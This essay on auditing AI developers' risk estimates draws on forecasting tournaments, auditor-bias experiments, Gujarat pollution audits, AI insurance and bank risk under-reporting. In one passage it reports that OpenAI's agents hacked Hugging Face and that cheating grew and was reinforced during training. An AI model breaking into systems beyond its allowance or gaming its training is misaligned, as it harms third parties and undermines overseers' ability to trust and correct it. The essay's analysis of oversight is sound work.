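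The two sides' predicted rulings might therefore converge while their beliefs stay far apart. This could help an auditor work out why they disagree. If a developer and a critic both know how the panel usually thinks, and both predict that it will estimate 3%, their remaining disagreement probably comes from background beliefs. If the developer predicts 0.5% and the critic predicts 10%, they are probably reading the evidence differently, perhaps because of self-interest. But people also tend to imagine that sensible strangers share their assumptions, so a gap between the predictions wouldn't prove bias.

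The choice of panel also affects the ruling, perhaps more than the evidence does. The tournament's superforecasters would have put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4%, and its AI specialists would have put it at 3%. Both groups could call themselves neutral in the sense that neither has a stake in a particular company's report. A developer allowed to choose between them could get a much lower ruling without making a better case.

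### The objection that the numbers mean nothing

Some critics think policymakers should not use such probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but no past cases are similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from physics and the record of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is the forecaster's personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

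Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting very different kinds of events, although a good track record would normally be a reason to trust someone's judgment. They add that ordinary scoring rules barely penalize exaggerated estimates of rare events. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but the second never gives an estimate below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing the first to be better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

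They accept that reciprocal scoring worked in the Covid experiments, but don't think it solves this problem. Reciprocal scoring relies on forecasters getting closer to the truth when they try harder, and trying harder can't do much where there is little evidence to find. They also point out that the tournament's published medians give future forecasters an easy number to copy. The same could happen with a panel that rules on a developer's reports year after year. Everyone could predict last year's ruling with a small adjustment, and their agreement would look like knowledge even though it came from copying.

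The objection is a persuasive reason not to treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but a weaker reason not to ask for a number. A company that releases a model after grading its risk "very low" has already relied on somebody's judgment of a rare event, and the verbal grade has no firmer basis than a percentage would. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to public policy and allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. An audit is somewhere between a private decision and public policy, and is closer to public policy if a regulator acts on the result.

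Their essay focuses on why estimates might be too high, because people were using high estimates to argue for restricting AI. A developer uses a low estimate to argue that it should be allowed to proceed, so an auditor has more reason to worry that the estimate is too low. One reader commented that the uncertainty applied to the essay's own claims too, and asked how it could claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk.

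Reporting a range would avoid some of the false precision. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. A single number between them would hide how much is unknown. If a developer and a panel each gave a lower and an upper figure, the auditor could see whether they disagreed about the danger itself or about how much the evidence had ruled out.

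### Narrower questions that do get answers

Narayanan and Kapoor see more use in forecasting milestones, such as AI systems' scores on particular tests or their effects on the economy. Forecasters can build a track record on such questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions in a 2019 set on AI progress had unambiguous answers by June 2023. Some of the others had not yet come due.

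The persuasion tournament also included short-run questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The following table gives the average probability that each group assigned in 2022 to the actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

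| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The exact values of these past forecasts matter less than the direction of their errors. The two groups disagreed sharply about extinction, but both erred in the same direction about progress, and the superforecasters erred by more. The four outcomes are closely related, so they are not four independent failures. Still, an auditor might naturally choose superforecasters as neutral judges, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the superforecasters' estimates were the better ones if anyone had to rely on one group.

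Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, and the specialists' median forecasts were further off on those questions. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to prefer a panel to a single judge.

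An auditor could ask a developer similar questions, such as whether a new search of old transcripts will find another break-in within six months. Suppose a company gives a 5% chance to each of 40 such unwelcome findings, and eight occur when it should have expected two. If the findings are independent, an accurate forecaster would see eight or more less than once in a thousand such sets. The auditor would then have good evidence that the company underestimates its problems. No number of safe years could provide such evidence against a catastrophe estimate of 0.01%.

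A question can also be too narrow to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Both writers agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, which they think is weak evidence of a machine's effect on the world. A developer could similarly predict test scores accurately and still be wrong about what those scores mean for safety.

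In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the long-run risks. An auditor therefore couldn't have used forecasters' short-run records to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

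## Are auditors and hired advisers biased too?

The neutral-judge method needs a judge with no stake in the ruling. Hired outside experts are the obvious candidates, but experiments suggest that professional auditors and paid advisers tend to side with whoever hired them, even when they earn a bonus for being impartial. In a field experiment in India, however, environmental auditors reported much more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

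### The same accounts, a different client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases about questions that American accounting rules didn't clearly answer, such as when a company should record revenue or how it should treat research costs. The researchers told half of the auditors that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor. The auditors then decided whether the company's accounts complied with the rules.

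Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an investor (p = 0.037). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 15 percentage points for the difference, so the effect could be trivial or large. The auditors also gave their own view of the correct accounting, and those who imagined working for the company tended to favour the company. Moore and colleagues call this difference insignificant (p = 0.081), but the test statistic they report corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

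A real client would probably have more influence, because these auditors had no client to meet, no fee to lose and no need to justify their decisions. They were also on their guard, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. That may partly explain why they rejected almost three quarters of the accounts, when auditors normally approve the vast majority, but the researchers had also deliberately chosen accounts that stretched the rules. Longer experience as an auditor made no detectable difference.

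The experiment can't show which group judged better, since the cases had no clear answers. Auditors working for an investor may have been too harsh.

### Advisers with a bonus for impartiality

In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues asked people working for one side a question very close to the neutral-judge question. Each experiment had 112 participants, recruited through newspapers and campus flyers, in groups of four made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The buyer and seller each valued the company, and their agents either endorsed that value or suggested changes, in reports that both sides saw. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

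Each agent also gave the researchers a valuation that neither side saw. The instructions asked agents to state their true belief as impartially as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3. The researchers varied how they paid the agents in the first of these experiments and how well the agents knew their clients in the second.

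| Agents | Average private valuation | Difference from the professors' figure | Agents' own estimate of how far their role had moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' agents, pay experiment | $9.8m | −$4.2m | −$0.1m |
| Sellers' agents, pay experiment | $17.6m | +$3.6m | +$0.9m |
| Buyers' agents, closeness experiment | $11.3m | −$2.7m | −$0.6m |
| Sellers' agents, closeness experiment | $16.5m | +$2.5m | +$1.1m |

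The third column is calculated from the published averages, but the paper's text gives $2.9 million instead of $3.6 million for the sellers' agents in the pay experiment. In both experiments, the agents' private valuations favoured their clients, and the gap between the two sides was far too large to be due to chance. The two sides erred by similar amounts in opposite directions, so the averages of their valuations in the two experiments, $13.7 million and $13.9 million, are very close to the professors' figure. Someone who heard from both sides could have cancelled out most of the average bias.

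The agents knew that their roles had biased them, but they greatly underestimated how much. In the pay experiment, they rated their own bias at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The sellers' agents thought their role had added $0.9 million, but subtracting that amount would have removed only about a quarter of their error. Agents also overestimated their accuracy. In the closeness experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were. A reviewer who sincerely declares a conflict of interest and tries to allow for it may therefore correct far too little.

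### Pay and personal closeness

In the pay experiment, some agents received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus a payment that rose with their client's success in the negotiation. The rest received $3 plus up to $10 of "future business", which the client could award or withhold at no personal cost. The pay scheme made no detectable difference to the private valuations. Even the agents on a fixed fee gave valuations that favoured their clients, although they gained nothing by it and risked losing the accuracy bonus.

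Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan client influenced the agents' beliefs more than money did, but their experiment was too small to show that pay doesn't matter. It had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay scheme. The average gap between the answers of buyers' and sellers' agents was $7.8 million. A rough calculation from the spread of the answers suggests that this gap would have had to differ by about $8 million from one pay scheme to another before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

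Pay may have had more effect on what agents told their clients. Only 17% of agents hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation outright, compared with about half of the other agents, although the published statistics leave some doubt about whether this difference was due to chance. Two thirds of the changes suggested by the agents hoping for business would have made the valuation more favourable to the client, so they were not being stricter. A reviewer who suggests many edits could likewise be trying to help the developer, so the number of edits is a poor measure of independence.

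In the closeness experiment, every agent received a fixed $9. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. These differences had no detectable effect on the gap between the valuations of buyers' agents and sellers' agents. Agents who never met their clients erred in the client's favour by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others (p = 0.11), which is weak evidence that keeping agents and clients apart helps. The buyers and sellers also gave private valuations, which were $7.4 million apart, compared with $5.2 million for their agents. Hired advisers may be somewhat less biased than the people they work for, though Moore and colleagues did not test that difference.

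The agents always gave their public report before their private valuation. A seller's agent who had just argued for a high price might more easily remember the reasons for a high price. No group answered in the opposite order, so it is unknown whether asking for the impartial valuation first would have reduced the bias. The participants in these two experiments were also not professionals, and the $3 reward was small. But the results agree with those from the accident case, where a wide gap also remained despite a bonus for predicting the judge's award.

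### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Moore and colleagues doubt that harsher penalties would make auditors objective, because people can't choose to correct a bias whose size they don't recognise. Bazerman and other colleagues had earlier argued that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether better incentives could change auditors' reports anyway.

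They worked in the Indian state of Gujarat, where since 1996 highly polluting factories have had to hire and pay a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards that resemble some proposals for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

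The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new arrangement. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The less accurate half received 35,000 or 40,000 rupees per audit, and the more accurate half received 52,500.

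Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of factories met the limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would look compliant without being conspicuously good. The new arrangement made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

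Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new arrangement. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new arrangement were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters were discharging cleaner water. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings. Factories had reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. An honest audit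 of an AI company might change much less if nobody acted on its findings.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this payment had a separate effect, though the evidence comes from timing rather than random assignment. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe.

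### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors mostly resemble Ben, who knows that the number he reports is too low. Someone who writes down a reading without taking it has not sincerely misjudged the evidence. The agents in the valuation experiments are more like Ana, because they gave biased answers in private even though doing so earned them less. Selecting and paying outside reviewers independently may therefore stop them from knowingly shading their reports, but there is much less reason to expect it to remove a sincere bias.

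The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy, because a second team can't measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is really "very low" the way it can remeasure a chimney. It could still check some of the evidence behind that grade by repeating a capability test, rereading a random fifth of the transcripts or recounting the answers to a staff survey.

AI reviewers also depend on developers' willingness to be evaluated. The Gujarat auditors did not, because factories there risked closure if they failed to submit an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe AI developers as taking part in evaluations voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts whose terms they negotiate individually. Reviewers who want access to the next model therefore have a reason to avoid findings that might lose them that access, and METR has acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected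 some of its decisions. Philanthropy and developers each pay for part of the work. A central fund could replace the developers' money, but reviewers could still lose access.

The field is also very small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on the safety evaluation of frontier AI, and that METR has between 21 and 50 staff. Gujarat had roughly 40 private audit firms to assign to factories, but frontier AI has only a handful of qualified organisations, so random assignment would often give a developer the reviewer it already had.

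### Independence rules

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Auditors' pay could not depend on their findings, and an audit firm could not also sell consulting to the company. People moving between developers and auditors would face a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and an oversight board could inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials. A similar proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) would borrow its accreditation and independence rules from the EU's system of "notified bodies", the organisations that check products against European standards. It would also create groups like audit committees inside AI companies to monitor the relationship with the auditor.

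Strict rules against conflicts of interest would shrink an already small pool of experts. Many specialists in frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They suggest that recent employees of these companies could work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors instead of leading an audit. A limit on the share of income an auditor can earn from one client would also be hard to meet. Other industries often set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but an auditor with five equal clients earns 20% from each, and there are few frontier developers to audit.

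A more basic objection is that the developer still hires the auditor under such rules. Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's findings may still hope for next year's contract. They list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is so little evidence, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could benefit if audits became common.

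Legislators in several places have proposed licensing private organisations to verify developers' safety. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, responds to the worry that companies would grade themselves by noting that, under one federal bill, a government body would decide how much risk is acceptable and the verifier would only check models against that standard. This would stop a developer from setting its own threshold, but a fixed standard doesn't make the person applying it impartial. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' study all applied the same accounting rules, and Gujarat's auditors falsified readings against a limit they had no power to change.

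### Making insurers pay for mistakes

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) compares verifiers chosen by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but that would require the technical expertise they lacked when they turned to private verifiers. Weil would instead give the job to insurers.

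Under his proposal, the law would require developers to carry liability insurance, and the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. It could hire the same specialists who now work for developers, make cover conditional on fixing a safety problem, and reassess the developer before a major training run. It would also charge more when it couldn't tell how dangerous a system was, so the developer would save money by being open.

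Insurers have funded safety testing before. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because appliance buyers are usually the people a faulty product might hurt, so they demand safe ones. But a cyberattack by an AI model may harm someone who never bought anything from the developer.

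Auditors who imagined working for an investor approved fewer accounts than those who imagined working for the company. A specialist hired by an insurer would be in much the same position as the investor's auditors, so having an insurer hire the reviewers could make them stricter, though perhaps only by a few percentage points. They still would not be neutral, and an insurer might even prefer a high risk estimate if it could use one to justify a higher premium.

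Insurers may also know too little to set an accurate price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their clients run, how clients govern them or whether clients' safety controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never gained the means of verification they needed to make clients safer as well as charge them for the risk. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover. A developer that could not legally operate without cover would also have a strong reason to let the insurer examine its models and safety controls.

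According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to explore excluding liabilities that arise from businesses' use of AI. If no insurer offered the cover that developers were required to buy, the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil accepts a milder outcome, in which a developer that can't afford the premium for its plans has to slow down or change direction.

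Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* notes that the insurers who do want the business gain from wider adoption of AI because it gives them a new market. They therefore have an incentive to approve developers as well as to price their risk carefully. A post published by the Institute for Law and AI raises the question of whether insurers will reduce harm or "merely shield their policyholders from liability with legal maneuvering". Either approach can reduce an insurer's losses, but only preventing harm helps the public. The post's writer works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk. The academic paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also has a contact address at that company, although the company didn't fund the research, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

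Insurance is weakest for the catastrophes that developers' risk reports focus on most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and that its insurer can pay at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million, about 1% of it. Halving the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year but save the developer perhaps $5 million in premiums. Weil acknowledges that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, and having courts award punitive damages after near misses. He also expects many precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment of models during tests, to make catastrophes less likely.

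For the remaining risk, Weil would require insurers to publish their assessments and make them liable for false ones. That might deter an insurer from knowingly understating a risk. But if its staff sincerely believed that a catastrophe had a 0.01% chance, a court would struggle to show that their estimate was false.

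## How do incentives change when the reader of the estimate is an auditor?

Players in the accident experiments had almost no reason to lie when predicting the ruling, because their predictions stayed private and were rewarded only for accuracy. The gap between the two sides' predictions is therefore good evidence of sincere bias. A developer that gives its prediction to an auditor has more at stake, because other people will act on it.

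| | Litigant in the accident experiments | AI developer reporting to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence? | Both sides have the same 27 pages | The developer holds most of it and chooses much of what the auditor sees |
| Does an opponent argue the other side? | Yes, face to face | Usually not |
| Does a ruling always come? | Yes, the judge has already made it | No, unless someone appoints a judge |
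| What does the number trigger? | A small reward if it is accurate | Perhaps a release, a delay or a regulator's questions |
| Do the parties meet again? | No, they play once | Usually, at the next model or the next annual audit |

A plaintiff who ignores an awkward witness can expect the defendant to bring that witness up, but a developer that omits awkward evidence is challenged only if the auditor happens to find it. The developer can also limit where the auditor looks. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, they reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI published its own account of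 the training, acknowledging that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. The admission was candid, but the investigators had not been able to check whether it was complete.

Repeated audits have mixed effects. An auditor who sees the same developer every year can record how far its estimates were off and in which direction, which nobody can do with a litigant who appears once. But a developer that admits a weakness this year can expect questions about it next year, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason not to press too hard.

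### When a court might read the list of weaknesses

Listing the weaknesses of one's own case narrowed the prediction gap in the 1997 experiment, but those lists stayed private. A developer's staff would write theirs for an auditor, and a court might eventually read them. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley tells AI developers that audit reports "may inadvertently become roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings may become evidence in enforcement actions or lawsuits. The firm advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which lets clients keep some communications with their lawyers out of court.

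Suppose Ana lists ten weaknesses in her risk estimate, and a company lawyer deletes the three that would look worst in a lawsuit. Those three are probably also the most likely to change a neutral evaluator's mind. The auditor can't distinguish the remaining seven from a complete list of seven, so a short list is only weak evidence of a strong case.

The exercise might still help Ana, since she had to think of all ten before the lawyer deleted any. An auditor could preserve that benefit by letting her keep the list and asking only for the prediction she makes afterwards. But the auditor could not then check whether she had made a serious list. And if Ana knows that a court could demand whatever she writes, she may avoid looking for the worst weaknesses.

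### How far would a developer shade its report?

A simple formula separates the deliberate part of an understatement from the sincere part. Suppose a panel will rate the risk from a model on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most dangerous, and the developer has to report its prediction of that rating. Let r be the developer's report and J the panel's ruling. The developer gains s for each point by which its report is lower, perhaps because a lower number makes a release easier. It also pays a penalty of k(r − J)² for missing the ruling, where a larger k means a harsher penalty. Its payoff, apart from a constant, is

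−s × r − k(r − J)²

The developer does not know J when it reports, but it has an expectation, m. On average, the squared miss equals (r − m)² plus the variance of J, which measures the developer's uncertainty about the ruling. Nothing it reports can change that variance, so only the first term affects its choice. Lowering the report by a small amount gains s per point and costs about 2k(m − r) per point. The developer does best to go on lowering it until the two are equal, which gives

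r = m − s/(2k)

Suppose an unbiased reader of the file would expect a ruling of 40, but the developer's staff sincerely expect 32 because of an 8-point downward bias. If s = 2 and k = 0.1, the developer shades its report by 2/(2 × 0.1) = 10 points and reports 22. If the auditor doubles the penalty to k = 0.2, the shading halves to 5 points and the report rises to 27. With k = 1, the developer reports 31. No penalty would lift the report above 32, because the staff believe 32 is the most accurate answer.

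Payment for accuracy therefore works on Ben, who knows he is reporting too low a number. It doesn't reduce Ana's bias unless the prospect of a penalty makes her read the evidence differently, and the experiments with rewards for accuracy give little reason to rely on that. The formula also covers a developer that gains by looking cautious. Such a developer has a negative s, so it reports a higher number than it believes.

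An auditor who sees a report of 22 cannot tell how much of the error is deliberate. With enough rulings, the auditor could separate deliberate error from sincere bias by varying the penalty. In the example, if the rulings average 40, the average signed error is −18 when k = 0.1 and −13 when k = 0.2. Doubling the penalty halves the deliberate part, so the 5-point reduction implies that the developer was shading by 10 points when k = 0.1. The other 8 points are sincere bias. This method needs far more rulings than any developer is likely to receive. If individual errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, the auditor would need about 70 rulings at each penalty level to distinguish a 5-point difference clearly from chance. The calculation also assumes that the developer's gain from a low report stays the same throughout.

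If the panel rules on half of the reports, chosen at random, the expected penalty halves. In the original example, the shading then doubles to 20 points and the developer reports 12. The auditor could restore the incentive by doubling the penalty in the cases the panel rules on, provided the developer can afford to pay it and believes the auditor will collect.

The penalty weakens further if the panel reads the developer's number before ruling. If the panel moves halfway from its own view towards the report, each point the developer shades off its estimate adds only half a point to the gap between the report and the ruling. Because the penalty depends on the square of that gap, it falls to a quarter of its previous size, and the developer's best amount of shading rises from 10 points to 40. A developer that expected 32 would therefore report the lowest value on the scale.

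In practice, developers often gain by getting an estimate below a threshold rather than from each point they take off it. Suppose that any report of 30 or more delays a release, that the developer loses 20 units from the delay, and that it gains nothing else from a low number. With k = 0.1, a developer that expects a ruling of 32 can report 29 at an expected extra loss of 0.1 × 3² = 0.9, far less than the loss from a delay. If it expects 50, reporting 29 would add an expected loss of 0.1 × 21² = 44.1, so it does better to report honestly and accept the delay. If all values are whole numbers, every developer that expects a ruling between 30 and 43 would report 29. Gujarat's pollution auditors produced the same pattern, with many readings just inside the legal limit. An auditor should therefore be most suspicious of estimates just below a threshold, even though the individual understatements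 there may be small.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

Large banks, for example, estimate the risk of their own trading with a figure called value at risk, and regulators use it to decide how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators count the days, called exceptions, when losses exceed the reported figure.

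Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used these exceptions to test whether banks understated their risk when they were short of capital. A bank with accurate estimates should have about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however much risk it takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher number. Their sample had 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The average was 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the expected rate. But it was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, when banks were reporting more risk than they needed to, and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis.

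The crisis surprised almost everyone, so those extra exceptions could have been honest mistakes. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. Under simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank reported about 20% less risk than a truthful bank would.

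That figure is plausible. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, a bank that reports only 80% of its true value at risk will have losses above the reported figure on about 3% of days, or roughly twice a quarter. The saving is also large enough to matter. In 2008, the banks in the sample needed an average of about $1.7 billion in capital for their trading risk, and a fifth of that is more than $300 million.

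Regulators already had a penalty for too many exceptions. They multiplied a bank's reported risk by 3 to set its capital requirement, but raised the multiplier after the fifth exception in a year, up to a maximum of 4 after the tenth. A bank that reported 80% of its risk would lose the whole saving once its multiplier reached 3.75, because 0.8 × 3.75 = 3. But the penalty came later, if at all, and a bank short of capital needed relief immediately. By the time the multiplier rose, the bank might have recovered or found new investors. In the formula, s was highest when capital was scarce, while k stayed the same. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a capital shortfall of one standard deviation was associated with 4.35 extra exceptions.

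Begley and colleagues also looked at banks near the point where the penalties begin. Banks with at least four exceptions in the previous three quarters could expect to reach five within the year whatever they did, so they had less to lose from further exceptions. Banks with four to eight averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. Poor risk models could explain much of this difference, since they would tend to produce many exceptions in both periods. The researchers argue that model quality is unlikely to change abruptly at the threshold, and a comparison limited to banks with two to seven past exceptions gives a similar difference (2.48 against 0.50). However, only 24 of the 445 observations were in the group just above the threshold, so this test is weaker than the main comparison.

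The title calls the under-reporting strategic, but counts of exceptions can't show what a bank's risk managers believed. To calculate value at risk, they must choose how many years of market history to use and how much weight to give recent turmoil. When banks were short of capital, their reported risk responded less to recent volatility. Managers might have chosen a calm period knowing that it was misleading, or they might have convinced themselves that the turmoil was exceptional and would soon end. The evidence shows that a shortage of capital lowers reported risk, but not how much of the change is deliberate.

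A second study, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), comes closer to measuring the prediction gap. It compares banks' risk estimates for the same syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower together. Banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates to regulators than the other banks in their syndicates. Safer borrowers can't explain the difference, because the banks in a syndicate share the same borrower. The pattern also held after accounting for lasting differences between banks, such as a habit of optimism.

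These results should worry an AI auditor, since the banks under-reported even though their figures were tested against results every trading day. A developer's estimate of catastrophic risk gets no such test. However, a bank knew almost exactly how much capital a lower number would save, while a developer's gain from writing "very low" instead of "low" is harder to quantify and may sometimes be zero. The effect of timing probably applies to developers too. A developer that is about to sell shares or has fallen behind a rival has more to gain from a low estimate than it did a year earlier, so a penalty that was adequate then may be too small now.

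### Should missing evidence count against the developer?

A developer can also withhold evidence instead of misreporting a number. Buck Shlegeris describes the dilemma this creates for assessors. If they make their best guess about whatever a developer has not disclosed, any developer whose performance is surprisingly bad does better by not disclosing it. If they give a bad score for missing evidence, developers have a reason to disclose, but readers can no longer take the score as an estimate of the risk, and the developer can tell people that the assessor has no idea what is going on.

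AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or useful to them. Shlegeris thinks employees find this objection especially persuasive because they can see private information that contradicts the score. Auditors most need to persuade employees, who are best placed to fix or report a problem.

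The dilemma disappears in a simple case. Suppose three developers have true risk scores of 20, 50 and 80, and each can either prove its score or stay silent. If the auditor gives every silent developer the average of 50, the one with 20 will disclose and the one with 80 won't. An auditor who notices this will give the silent developers 65, the average of the remaining two scores. The developer with 50 then gains by disclosing, so only the one with 80 stays silent. A score of 80 for silence is harsh, but it is also the best estimate, because a developer with a lower score would disclose rather than accept it.

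The argument fails if developers have other reasons for silence. A company with excellent security may refuse to describe it because a description would help attackers. Suppose half of the silent developers are protecting secrets and have a true risk score of 20, while the other half are hiding bad news and have a true score of 80. The best estimate for a silent developer is then 50. A score of 80 would be right for the developers hiding bad news but 60 points too high for the others. At 50, though, the developers with bad news have no reason to disclose it, because disclosure would raise their score to 80. The auditor could publish a risk estimate and a separate grade for disclosure, but anyone who needs a single number to make a decision would still have to choose how to combine them.

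If developers had better ways to share confidential information with auditors, withholding it would be more revealing. In August 2026, AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side could read freely. As MINT Lab explains, Google never saw the test questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights, the numbers that define it. However, AVERI could not inspect all of the code, Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was working as promised, and the model was small enough to run on one chip. The trial also protected only test questions and model weights, while much of the evidence behind a risk report consists of internal messages, incident records and people's opinions. Still, where such a method is available, a developer can no longer say that confidentiality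 makes an outside test impossible.

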